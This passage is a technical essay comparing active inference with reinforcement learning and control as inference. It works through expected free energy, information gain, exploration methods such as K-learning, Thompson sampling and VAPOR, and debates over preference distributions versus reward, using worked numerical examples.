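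$$G(u)\approx-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid u)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]}_{\text{preference satisfaction}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid u)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,u)\,\|\,q(s\mid u)\big)\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The information gain is the plan's epistemic value. The approximation leaves out the average KL divergence from the real posterior to the preference-based one. This divergence is never negative, so the approximate score is never higher than the original.

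Da Costa and colleagues assume that the omitted term is close to zero, but it can be large. Suppose the caregiver has preferences about hunger rather than crying, and gives the sated state a probability of 0.9. With the likelihoods in A, this implies a preferred crying rate of 17%. For ignoring the baby, the omitted term is 0.36, larger than the remaining risk of 0.26. Feeding beats ignoring by 0.62 in the original form but by only 0.34 in the approximate one.

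The approximate score exactly equals ambiguity plus a risk measured over observations, D_KL(q(o|u) ‖ p_C(o)). The two forms therefore agree without approximation if the modeller specifies preferences over observations from the start. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) defines expected free energy this way. Proponents also try to derive the score from ordinary variational inference by adding special priors to the model, as in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, or by adding entropy corrections, as in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026).

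With the original preferences about crying, the caregiver's three actions have these one-step scores:

| Action | Chance of crying | −ln preference, on average | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 10% | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Sing | 49.5% | 1.193 | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.679 |
| Ignore | 48.5% | 1.171 | 0.271 | 0.478 | 0.422 | 0.900 |

G equals the third column minus the fourth, and also the fifth plus the sixth. Feeding scores best. Singing and ignoring leave the baby equally likely to be hungry, and crying is slightly more likely after singing, but singing scores better than ignoring because the caregiver learns more from what follows. That information would not count under the ordinary standard of expected reward, because the calculation looks only one step ahead and the caregiver has no later decision in which to use it.

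### Choosing a plan

The agent turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each plan's probability proportional to exp(−γG(u)). The precision γ is one over the temperature. At γ = 1, the caregiver feeds the baby with probability 0.44, sings with 0.31 and ignores it with 0.25. At γ = 4, the probability of feeding rises to 0.74. Da Costa and colleagues interpret precision as confidence in the choice of plan and link it to the neurotransmitter dopamine. Many versions also include a prior that favours habitual plans.

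When plans have several steps, the agent finds the probability of each first action by adding up the probabilities of the plans that begin with it. It then takes the most probable first action, or samples one according to these probabilities, and repeats the process after the next observation.

### An action that only informs

The value that active inference places on information is easiest to see when the available actions differ in nothing else. Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails. The agent can lift the cup, or it can look at a screen that displays "heads" or "tails" at random. With either action, the two possible observations are equally likely, and the agent's preference distribution gives every observation the same probability.

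The average of −ln preference is therefore ln 2 = 0.693 for both actions. Lifting the cup reveals the hidden state, an information gain of 0.693, so its score is 0. The screen reveals nothing about the coin, so its score is 0.693. The other form gives the same scores. Neither action has any risk, because the predicted observations match the preferred ones, while the screen has an ambiguity of 0.693 and the lifted cup has none. At unit precision, the agent lifts the cup with probability

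$$\frac{\exp(0)}{\exp(0)+\exp(-0.693)}=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac12}=\frac{2}{3}$$

At γ = 4, the probability rises to 0.94. An agent that chose by a softmax over expected log preference alone would lift the cup half the time.

The difference of ln 2 is one bit of information, which improves the score as much as doubling an outcome's probability in the preference distribution. The result depends on how the modeller describes the world. The screen counts as uninformative because the model treats its display as noise. If the modeller included the display's content among the hidden states, looking at it would also resolve 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and the actions would tie.

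### Learning the model

So far, the agent has known its likelihoods and transitions. If it has to learn them, it needs beliefs about these parameters too, and another information gain enters the score. For an unknown likelihood A, the expected free energy gains the term

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid u)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(A\mid o,s,u)\,\|\,q(A)\big)\big]$$

Proponents call this gain *novelty*. The caregiver learns about the present state by finding out whether the baby is hungry now, and about the likelihood by finding out what crying means in general. In the discrete agent, learning the likelihood amounts to counting how often each observation accompanies each state.

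Novelty fades with experience. Suppose the caregiver knows the baby is sated but not how often a new lullaby will make it cry, and considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first trial has an expected information gain of 0.193. After eighteen trials, nine of them with crying, the next one has an expected gain of only 0.024. Its outcome is still as unpredictable as a coin toss, but seeing it would barely change the caregiver's estimate of the rate.

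In 2025 Friston and colleagues added a third kind of information gain, about the structure of the model. They tested it on a game where the agent must discover the rule that makes a choice correct, and can see a ball's colour only by looking at it. The agent considers several possible rules and looks where the result should best distinguish between them. They describe this as a partial solution to discovering rules from scratch, because the agent already has a model of everything in the game except that rule.

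### Sophisticated inference

Scoring every plan becomes impractical as plans get longer. With three actions and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans, and each further step triples the number. Da Costa and colleagues suggest abandoning a plan as soon as its score is much worse than the best found so far, but they acknowledge that this will not be enough for long horizons.

Fixed plans also have the weakness described earlier, that later actions cannot depend on what the agent has seen. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, address it with a different way of looking ahead. A naive agent asks what will happen if it acts in a certain way. A sophisticated agent also asks what it would then believe, and what it would do given those beliefs. If b is the agent's present belief, b′ its updated belief after observation o, and g the expected free energy of a single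 step, the score becomes

$$G(b,a)=g(b,a)+\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid b,a)}\Big[\sum_{a'}q(a'\mid b')\,G(b',a')\Big]$$

The paper illustrates the difference with a slot machine that has three arms. One outer arm wins and the other loses, but the player does not know which. The centre arm pays nothing but gives a cue showing which outer arm wins. A player who has pulled one outer arm cannot switch to the other. Suppose the player has two moves, the cue and the payoffs are completely reliable, and the log preferences for winning, doing neither and losing are 2, 0 and −2, up to an additive constant.

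A naive agent scores its second move as though it had learned nothing from the first. Every move has an average log preference of 0 and an apparent information gain of 0.693, because an outer arm's payoff also reveals which arm wins. All plans therefore tie at −1.386. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will know the winning arm after pulling the centre arm. Its possible second moves then score −2, 0 and 2, which average −1.70 when weighted by their softmax probabilities. Subtracting the first move's information gain gives the centre arm a score of −2.40. Pulling an outer arm first scores −0.69, because its second payoff is as likely to be a loss as a win. With a precision of 1, the agent starts with the centre arm with probability 0.73.

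In the paper's version, payoffs can be probabilistic, which makes the outer arms less informative. Even a naive agent then starts in the centre, though only for the information. According to the paper, the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. This equality holds for fixed plans, but a policy of checking the cue and then choosing the winning arm has a higher expected payoff. An ordinary reward maximiser that plans with policies would therefore also start in the centre.

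Looking ahead in this way means searching a tree that branches on observations as well as actions. With three actions and two possible observations, ten steps produce 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, paths. Friston and colleagues therefore stop following a branch when the probability of an action or observation falls below a threshold such as 1/16. In the example, the losing arm has a probability of 0.016 after the cue, so this rule would remove it. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) replaces the forward search with dynamic programming. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the tree to two agents, with branches alternating between their actions.

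The recursion resembles the Bellman equation, with beliefs in place of states. In the 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues conclude from this difference that "one cannot learn to be curious", because the information gained from an action changes as the agent learns, so no fixed mapping from observations to plans can capture it. Their argument rules out a mapping from the latest observation alone, but not one from the agent's whole belief state, which records what the agent has learned. Cooper (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, treats the score as a utility that depends on beliefs and uses it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples branches instead of following them all.

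### Planning in a learned world model

In March 2026, de Vries called the theoretical case for active inference solid but the engineering case "largely unvalidated", since most demonstrations had been small. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) later tested whether expected free energy can guide an agent that has to learn its whole model from scratch. They trained neural networks to predict how the agent's actions change its observations. Only the last layer of each network represents uncertainty, which gives a formula for the information gain that is quick to compute. The agent avoids tree search by repeatedly adjusting its planned actions in the direction that lowers expected free energy.

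The test used four standard control problems in which reward appears only near the goal. In one, the agent must swing a pendulum up and keep it there. Each agent had ten attempts, or episodes, and the authors repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows the percentage of time spent at the goal in the tenth episode. PETS is a reinforcement learning planner that also uses a learned model. The authors gave its exploration bonus the best weight they found for each problem.

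| Problem | Expected free energy | Without information gain | PETS with bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Without the information terms, the agent did worse than random on three problems. When the goal lies beyond the planning horizon, every plan satisfies the preferences equally badly, so the agent stays near its starting point. On the cart-pole, random movements often reach the goal, and the information terms made no difference. We can conclude little from the mountain car result, since random actions did almost as well as the best agent.

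These results are good evidence that seeking information helps when rewards are rare. They are weaker evidence that active inference is better than reinforcement learning with an exploration bonus, because the agents also differed in their models and planners. Nuijten and de Vries also say that active inference does not remove the need to weigh exploration against reward. Dividing all log preferences by a number τ has the same effect on the best plan as multiplying the information gains by τ, so the scale of the preference distribution plays the same role as the weight a reinforcement learning designer would put on a bonus. One scale worked for all four problems, and on the three where the authors varied it, the agent still succeeded at a tenth of that scale. They expect the right scale to change on larger problems, because information gains grow with the number of dimensions in the model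 and preferences do not.

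## The case for keeping inference and decision apart

Many decision theorists and reinforcement learning researchers would use neither a success variable nor a preference distribution. They think an agent should base its beliefs only on evidence. A farmer's desire for rain, for example, is no reason to expect it. The agent should then rank outcomes with a separate reward or utility function and choose the policy with the highest expected reward. Defenders of this view also argue that an agent that plans with its own uncertainty in mind already explores the right amount, so nobody has to add a term for exploration. This is their answer to the main attraction of active inference, its built-in curiosity.

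### Exploration as part of planning

The argument uses the belief states of a POMDP. An agent that doesn't know how its world works can treat the missing facts as a hidden state. Its belief b will change as it acts, and a planner can take those changes into account. For a single choice that the agent repeats, with n rounds left,

$$V_n(b)=\max_a\Big[\mathbb{E}_b[r(a)]+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(b')\big]\Big]$$

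Here r(a) is the reward of action a, and b′ is the belief the agent will hold after seeing the result. An action that teaches the agent something useful raises the second term. The resulting policy is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning no other policy has a higher expected total reward under the agent's prior.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) compares control as inference with this standard on a very small problem. One action has a known reward of 1. A second action gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent does not know which. The other actions have known rewards slightly below 1, say 0.999.

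Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely. The unknown action then has the lowest expected reward, 0, but trying it once reveals which possibility is true. Over ten rounds, an agent that tries it first gets 20 in the good world. In the bad world it gets −2 and then nine rewards of 1, for a total of 7. The average is 13.5, compared with 10 for an agent that never tries it. Trying it first gives a higher expected total when more than three rounds remain, and a lower one when fewer than three remain. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on how long the agent can use what it learns. The equation calculates the value of exploring in units of reward, so no one has to decide separately how much reward a piece of information is worth.

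The difficulty is computational, as with POMDPs generally. Exact solutions are practical only in special cases, such as independent actions with no lasting effects, so every method for larger problems is an approximation. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that control as inference is a poor approximation for an agent that still has to learn about its world.

### One unknown action

An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the facts from the start. In the bad world, trying the unknown action once gives the agent −2 instead of 1, a regret of 3. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the action immediately, so its regret is 0 in the good world and 3 in the bad one, or 1.5 on average.

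*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, needs much less computation. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and does whatever would be best in that world. In this problem, the draw is a coin toss. If the agent draws the good world, it tries the unknown action and learns which world it is in. If it draws the bad world, it takes the known reward of 1, learns nothing and draws again in the next episode. If the world is actually good, the agent wastes one episode on average, for a regret of 1. If the world is actually bad, it eventually tries the unknown action and loses 3. Its worst-case regret is 3, and its average regret is 2.

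O'Donoghue and colleagues state that no algorithm can improve on a worst-case regret of 3. This is true of deterministic algorithms, since one that never tries the action loses 1 in every round of the good world. A randomised algorithm can do a little better when there are few rounds. With ten rounds, an agent that tries the action in the first round with probability 10/13, and otherwise never tries it, has an expected regret of 2.31 in either world. This advantage shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

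The control-as-inference agent chooses actions using a softmax over expected rewards. The unknown action has an expected reward of 0. One other action has a reward of 1, and the rest have rewards just below 1, so each of them is nearly as likely to be chosen as the action with reward 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent tries the unknown action with probability 0.039 if there are ten actions and 0.0037 if there are a hundred. Lowering the temperature makes the agent even less likely to try it. Even if the temperature is raised until the agent chooses uniformly at random, the agent takes, on average, as many rounds as there are actions to try the unknown one.

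The agent's beliefs include the possibility of +2, but it averages the reward before taking the exponential, so it treats an action that certainly gives 0 the same as one that may be the best available. This objection doesn't affect Levine's derivation, which assumes that the agent already knows the rewards. But it is a mathematical objection to the learning algorithms built on that derivation, because the averaging changes what they do and how much reward they lose.

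### K-learning

The repair that O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend reverses the order of the two operations. If β is one over the temperature, the weights that the two methods give to an action with an uncertain reward r are

$$\underbrace{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big)}_{\text{control as inference}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\beta r)\big]}_{\text{K-learning}}$$

For the unknown action, the first weight is 1 at every temperature. The second is ½exp(2β) + ½exp(−2β), which grows with β. K-learning also sets β by minimising an upper bound on the expected optimal value. With ten actions, this gives β ≈ 4.9. The table compares the methods in that case, counting regret up to and including the first try and allowing unlimited rounds.

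| Method | Chance of trying the unknown action in the first round | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1 | 1.5 |
| K-learning | 0.88 | 1.57 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5 | 2 |
| Control as inference, same temperature | 0.0008 | about 616 |

O'Donoghue and colleagues compared K-learning with control as inference as they varied the number of actions. They found that K-learning's average regret never exceeded 2.2, while control as inference's average regret grew in proportion to the number of actions, even at its best temperature.

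K-learning's weight is the same optimistic average that made the agent gamble in the Safe/Risky problem. The uncertainty in that problem was luck, which remains however often the agent plays. Here the agent is uncertain only because it hasn't yet tried the action, and one try would settle the matter, so optimism is a good way to make it explore.

Brendan O'Donoghue had introduced K-learning in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018), from the different starting point of an agent that likes risk when the risk comes from its own ignorance. In problems with many states, the algorithm uses a modified soft Bellman equation:

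$$K(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]+\frac{\sigma^2\beta}{2n(s,a)}+\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}[p(s'\mid s,a)]\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_a\exp\big(\beta K(s,a)\big)$$

The new second term is a bonus that shrinks as n(s,a) grows, where n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The constant σ reflects how uncertain the agent is at the start. The policy is a softmax of K. O'Donoghue proved that the policy's regret, averaged over the prior, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step falls towards zero.

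O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row at each step, moving either left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. On a grid of 20 rows, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning, the standard control-as-inference algorithm, did not. The same happened when the agents used small neural networks, with ensembles of up to 20 networks to represent uncertainty. On a wider set of benchmark tasks, K-learning and the Thompson-style agent performed about equally well, and soft Q-learning was clearly worse on the tasks that required exploration. It was also worse on two basic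 tasks, which O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute to a temperature they had tuned for DeepSea. They acknowledge that algorithms like soft Q-learning can perform extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

### The probability of being on the optimal path

O'Donoghue and colleagues object that the "optimality" in control as inference has little to do with the probability that an action really is optimal, given what the agent has seen. They do not reject inferring actions, and *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) develops an alternative based on that probability.

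The probability that an action is optimal must be defined with care, as an example with a chain of L states shows. At each state, the agent can leave the chain for a reward of 0 or move right for a tiny penalty. The reward at the last state is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and stays the same in every episode. The agent can find out which it is only by getting there. Moving right is therefore the optimal action with probability 0.5 at every state. An agent that uses this probability to make a fresh choice at each step will nearly always leave early. With 20 states, it needs about half a million episodes on average to reach the end, and soft Q-learning does no better.

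Setting out and then turning back is never optimal in either world. The agent should instead compute the probability that an action is optimal, given that all its earlier actions in the episode were optimal too. After one move to the right, this probability is 1 for continuing, because the first move was optimal only if the final reward is +1. Moving has taught the agent nothing about the reward, and the conditioning only keeps its actions consistent. The agent sets out half the time and then goes all the way, so it takes two episodes on average to reach the end. Thompson sampling does the same by keeping one sampled world for the whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent on average.

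Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so they approximate them with an algorithm called VAPOR. It looks for the visiting probabilities λ(s,a) that maximise

$$\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\Big[\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]+\sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\ln\lambda(s,a)}\Big]$$

where σ(s,a) measures the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The second term favours uncertain states and actions that the plan would otherwise rarely visit, and it vanishes where the agent has nothing left to learn. An ordinary entropy bonus keeps rewarding randomness even there. VAPOR reaches the end of the chain in the first episode, and it learned DeepSea faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks reached the peak score of a standard agent in about half as many frames. Compared with the same agent using a fixed entropy bonus, it needed about two thirds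 as many. The full algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem that grows with the number of states, actions and steps, and the proof of its efficiency assumes independent priors.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, return to the optimality variable and add a second yes-or-no variable for uncertainty. The agent's reward becomes a weighted average of the estimated reward and a measure of uncertainty, with more weight on the uncertainty where the agent knows less. They prove regret bounds close to the best possible. In a standard chain problem, their agent collected 3,473 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling and 3,078 for a planner that uses average beliefs and no bonus. They also found that Thompson sampling scaled poorly on DeepSea, contrary to the results of O'Donoghue and colleagues. They suspect that Thompson sampling resamples too often.

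Ma and Lee also prove that a confidently wrong prior can make their agent choose the worse action indefinitely. Bayes-optimal agents have the same weakness, because the amount they explore is optimal only according to their prior. In the problem with one unknown action, an agent that gives the good world a probability of 1% will not try the action unless more than 297 rounds remain, even if the good world is the real one.

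### What an information term adds

Active inference accounts for the agent's ignorance, so the objection to control as inference doesn't apply to it. Its weakness is how it weighs information against reward. Trying the unknown action has an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693. If the log preferences equal the rewards, an agent that looks one step ahead gives the unknown action a total of 0.693 and the known action a total of 1, so it favours the known action. If the modeller halves the log preferences, the totals become 0.693 and 0.5, and the agent favours the unknown action.

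Neither result depends on how many rounds remain. The first agent passes up the try even with a million rounds left. The second makes the try even in the last round, at an expected loss of 1, when it can no longer use the answer. Looking further ahead, as sophisticated inference does, corrects the first mistake but not the second.

Proponents can reply that the second agent has made no mistake, because it aims to gain knowledge as well as reward, and that regret in reward alone is therefore an unfair measure. Da Costa describes expected free energy as combining Bayes-optimal decisions with Bayes-optimal design, the choice of experiments for the information they yield. But if knowledge is a separate aim, the designer has added a goal, and the claim that the theory settles the balance between exploring and exploiting is much weaker. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020)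 gives conditions under which the two standards agree. With known transition probabilities, exact inference and a temperature approaching zero, standard active inference maximises reward only one step ahead, while the recursive version does so over any finite horizon. In that limit, log preferences outweigh any information gain, so the agent explores well because it looks ahead.

Two papers from 2026 examine more generally how to weigh information against cost. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that chooses the experiment with the highest score, calculated as information gain times a "curiosity" weight, minus expected cost. They prove that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth and its total regret stays within a bound if the weight is at least the smallest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available experiments. The required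 weight therefore rises if information gain falls faster than expected cost. However, the regret bound grows with the weight, so too much curiosity weakens the guarantee. Errors in the agent's estimate of cost also add to the bound at every step.

In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Melih Kandemir and Mustafa Mert Çelikok reach a less favourable result for agents that give information a fixed weight relative to reward. On some problems, both control as inference and standard active inference then have regret proportional to the number of episodes, so they keep losing reward at a steady rate. One reason is that a softmax with a fixed temperature keeps choosing bad actions. Always taking the action with the best score does not solve the problem, because the expected information gain shrinks faster than the error in the agent's estimates. Between an agent's hundredth and ten-thousandth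 try of an action, the typical error falls to a tenth of its earlier size, but the expected information gain falls to a hundredth. The agent can therefore stop choosing the best action while its estimate for that action is still too low, and never try it again.

Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it by the range of possible values makes it shrink at the right rate, so the average loss falls towards zero. This guarantee is no better than that of an established method based on uncertainty about value. The corrected version does have an advantage over that method when an adversary picks new goals after seeing the agent's data, because its information term does not depend on the goal. But when the agent must also learn which observations belong to the same underlying state, curiosity can make it prefer a worse action just because that action produces many different observations.

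### Wanting, expecting and the dark room

A separate, conceptual objection to active inference is that it seems to erase the distinction between beliefs and desires by representing preferred outcomes as expected ones. Someone whose belief doesn't match the world should change the belief, whereas someone with an unmet desire has a reason to change the world.

The best-known version of the objection is the *dark-room problem*. If living things act to minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising will happen, and stay there, but animals do not do this.

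Proponents answer that surprise depends on the model. An animal's model includes prior expectations about its body, such as being fed and warm, and staying in an empty room soon violates them. Suppose its preference distribution gives "fed" a probability of 0.99 and "hungry" 0.01. Staying is certain to lead to hunger, which has a surprisal of −ln 0.01 = 4.61. If going out leads to food 80% of the time, the average surprisal is 0.93, so the animal goes out. A second reply uses expected free energy, under which even a well-fed animal may leave because it can learn nothing more from the room. This reply needs additional assumptions, because expected free energy does not follow from the free energy principle alone.

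Both replies work as mathematics, but the first shows that "expectation" has two meanings. The animal forecasts food with probability 0.8 if it goes out and 0 if it stays. The 0.99 ranks outcomes, as a utility function does, rather than forecasting them, and a critic can define utility as the logarithm of the preference distribution. A third reply is to accept this and treat the preferences as desires written as probabilities. This removes the objection but gives up the claim to have done without a separate utility. Sebastian Gottwald and Daniel Braun have analysed the further question of whether a distribution expresses a goal in the same way as a reward.

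For the standard discrete agent, the complaint that belief and desire are mixed is about interpretation, because the agent uses its preferences only to score plans, not to update its beliefs about the present. Algorithms that actually mix the two make errors. If a caregiver used a 90% preference for a sated baby as the prior, they would put the probability of hunger at 0.47 after hearing crying, instead of 0.89. Exact conditioning on success has a similar fault, as does the form of expected free energy that updates beliefs with preferences. In these cases the objection is about the mathematics, and the remedy is to keep the forecast and the preference separate in the calculation, whatever they are called.

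### Byrnes and Leventov on what the principle explains

In 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, and Roman Leventov, who defended active inference, debated whether the free energy principle explains anything that simpler accounts do not. Byrnes argued that the principle holds by definition for anything that keeps its body intact, so it cannot imply a specific claim such as "animals learn a model of their surroundings". A simple organism in a perfectly uniform environment might learn nothing and would still satisfy it. Byrnes also said that every concrete claim he had met about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without the principle. Similarly, a thermostat is easier to understand as a feedback controller than as a system that predicts its preferred temperature.

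Leventov agreed that the principle is a mathematical tool and not an empirical claim, and treated active inference as a theory of agency that the principle inspired but does not entail. Leventov valued such a theory for its generality. Nobody knows how future AI systems will be designed, and a common vocabulary for goals and beliefs could apply to all of them. A reader of Byrnes's post argued instead that the principle defines an agent better than reinforcement learning does. Byrnes answered that someone who understands a robot's algorithm well enough can predict what the robot will do without defining "belief" or "agent". This is a good answer to the reader, but it does not address Leventov's argument about systems whose algorithms nobody knows yet.

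Leventov's main example was DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which Brett Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong. They used active inference to design the feedback and reported apparent learning within five minutes. Leventov thought the result would be hard to explain without active inference. A commenter replied that the average rally was only about one hit long and the improvement very small, and Leventov admitted to having only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract. Leventov also conceded that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning would describe such a culture equally well. If so, the culture's behaviour does not favour either theory, though the experiment is some evidence that active inference can suggest what to try.

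Byrnes and Leventov also disagreed about whether perception and action belong in one algorithm. Byrnes argued that the brain avoids wishful thinking because errors in predicting the senses correct its world model, while reward shapes its plans. This is why people do not keep opening their wallets in the hope of finding a wad of cash. Leventov held that the two processes share a body and affect each other, so scientists should also study them as a whole, much as engineers study the joint behaviour of two neural networks that train against each other. These positions are compatible, because a single equation can describe the combined behaviour of two processes that learn from different signals. Someone building such a system still has to know which signal trains which process.

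## Goals as rewards or as a distribution over outcomes

Proponents of active inference have often presented the preference distribution as a replacement for reward. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) solved the mountain-car problem by minimising free energy and remarked that they had not needed the concepts of reward, value or utility. *What is value* shows how prior beliefs can replace cost functions. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) write that each environment supplies its own reward signal in reinforcement learning, whereas an active inference agent carries its preferences into any environment. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* separates rewards, which mark states the agent tends to revisit, from punishments, which mark states where it is never found, whereas reinforcement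 learning usually treats a punishment as a negative reward.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, argue that someone still has to specify the distribution over outcomes, and that this amounts to designing a reward function. Converting between the two is easy. The logarithm of the preferences gives rewards, and the exponentials of the rewards, rescaled to sum to 1, give preferences. The encoding matters only if the two frameworks still lead to different actions after the conversion.

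### Where the goal enters the model

In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), Millidge, Seth and colleagues wrote both frameworks in the same notation, for plans and for policies, and concluded that they differ mainly in where they encode the goal. Control as inference encodes it in a likelihood, the probability of success given a state and action, and leaves the agent's model of the world unbiased. Active inference encodes it in the prior over observations, which biases the model towards futures the agent wants.

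The information-gain term follows from this choice. It enters the expected free energy because the preferred future, p(s|o) p_C(o), contains a posterior over states. Millidge and colleagues also tried a variant of active inference with the goal in the likelihood. The preferred future is then p_C(o|s) p(s|u), and comparing the agent's predictions with it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(s\mid u)-\ln p(s\mid u)-\ln p_C(o\mid s)\big]=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_C(o\mid s)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid u)\,\|\,p(s\mid u)\big)$$

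The posterior p(s|o) no longer appears, so there is no information gain term. The remaining KL divergence is zero if the agent's predictions follow its own model of the dynamics. If ln p_C(o|s) equals the reward, this is the control-as-inference objective for a fully observable world. Control as inference therefore explores only by acting randomly, while active inference directs the agent towards informative observations.

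In a partially observable world, Millidge and colleagues find an ambiguity term in control as inference and describe it as absent from active inference. But information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, so the expected free energy is also

$$G(u)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]+\text{ambiguity}-H\big(q(o\mid u)\big)$$

Their version of control as inference has the first two terms, and only the entropy of the predicted observations is missing. For the caregiver in *Crying Baby*, leaving it out widens feeding's lead over singing from 0.354 to 0.722. (The ambiguity disappears as well if the planner sums over observations it has not yet received, as it would over any other unknown. What is left is expected reward and the entropy of the actions.)

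The two frameworks also coincide when each plan determines the observation with certainty, because the ambiguity and the entropy are then both zero. When the agent can see the state but its actions have uncertain results, active inference has the same form as KL control. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) shows that a 2018 version of active inference, which multiplies the preference distribution directly into the model, is equivalent to control as inference, with the preference for an outcome serving as its probability of success.

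### Maximising and matching

The entropy of the predicted outcomes distinguishes an agent that maximises from one that matches. Suppose the preference distribution gives outcome A a probability of 0.8 and outcome B 0.2, and the agent can bring about either at will. A reward maximiser minimises the cross-entropy in the table, which is the average of −ln preference.

| Behaviour | Cross-entropy | KL divergence from the preferences |
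|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 0.500 | 0 |
| Always B | 1.609 | 1.609 |

A reward maximiser always picks A, while a matcher, which minimises the KL divergence, picks A only some of the time. The divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the behaviour, and the matcher's behaviour has an entropy of 0.500.

However, this requires the agent to compute one divergence for its overall distribution of outcomes, whereas active inference agents usually score each plan separately. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues prove in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022) that if the agent computes a divergence for each action and then averages them, the best policy is deterministic except when there are ties. In the example, the mix then scores 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500, and always choosing A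 is again the best policy.

Mixing can also come from the softmax. At a precision of 1, an active inference agent picks A with probability exp(−0.223) = 0.8, which matches the preferred distribution exactly. A control-as-inference agent with rewards of ln 0.8 and ln 0.2 does the same at a temperature of 1, because expected reward plus entropy equals minus the KL divergence. At a precision of 4, or a temperature of ¼, both agents pick A with probability 0.996. So this kind of matching is not unique to active inference. It is also not quite matching, because it depends on the number of actions. If a second button also produces B, then at a precision and temperature of 1 both agents' probability of picking A falls to 0.67, while an agent that matched its outcomes to the preferred distribution would still produce A 80% of the time.

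The frameworks lead to different choices when an action has a random outcome. If the options include a lottery that yields A 80% of the time and B 20%, its cross-entropy is 0.500, so a reward maximiser still chooses the action that guarantees A. If the agent will see the result clearly, the lottery also earns an information gain of 0.500, which reduces its expected free energy to 0, compared with 0.223 for A. The active inference agent therefore prefers the lottery, and a higher precision only makes it choose the lottery more reliably.

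This supports one of Gottwald and Braun's criticisms of preference distributions. They point out that an active inference agent's choice can reverse even when the probability of each observation stays the same. Suppose the lottery always leads to the same state, and only the reading the agent receives there is random. The agent learns nothing about the state, the ambiguity rises to 0.500, and the agent chooses the sure action. A reward maximiser whose reward depends on the readings ranks the actions the same way in both cases.

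Gottwald and Braun object more broadly that no principle dictates how to combine what the agent wants with what it predicts. The obvious method, drawing a goal from the preference distribution and inferring the action that would lead to it, ignores whether the goal is achievable. Suppose the agent's preferences give outcome A 80% and outcome B 20%. Only one action can produce A, and it works 1% of the time, while another action always produces B. An agent that draws its goals will try for A 80% of the time. If it conditions on success instead, with both actions equally likely beforehand, the attempt at A has a success probability of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and the other action 0.2, so the agent tries for A only 4% of the time. Expected free energy also takes achievability into account, but Gottwald and Braun object that it does so through a hand-built value function. That function depends on the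 very beliefs the agent is optimising, so perception and action minimise two different quantities. This undermines the claim that a single free energy governs both, though it does not show that the agent behaves badly.

### Is matching safer?

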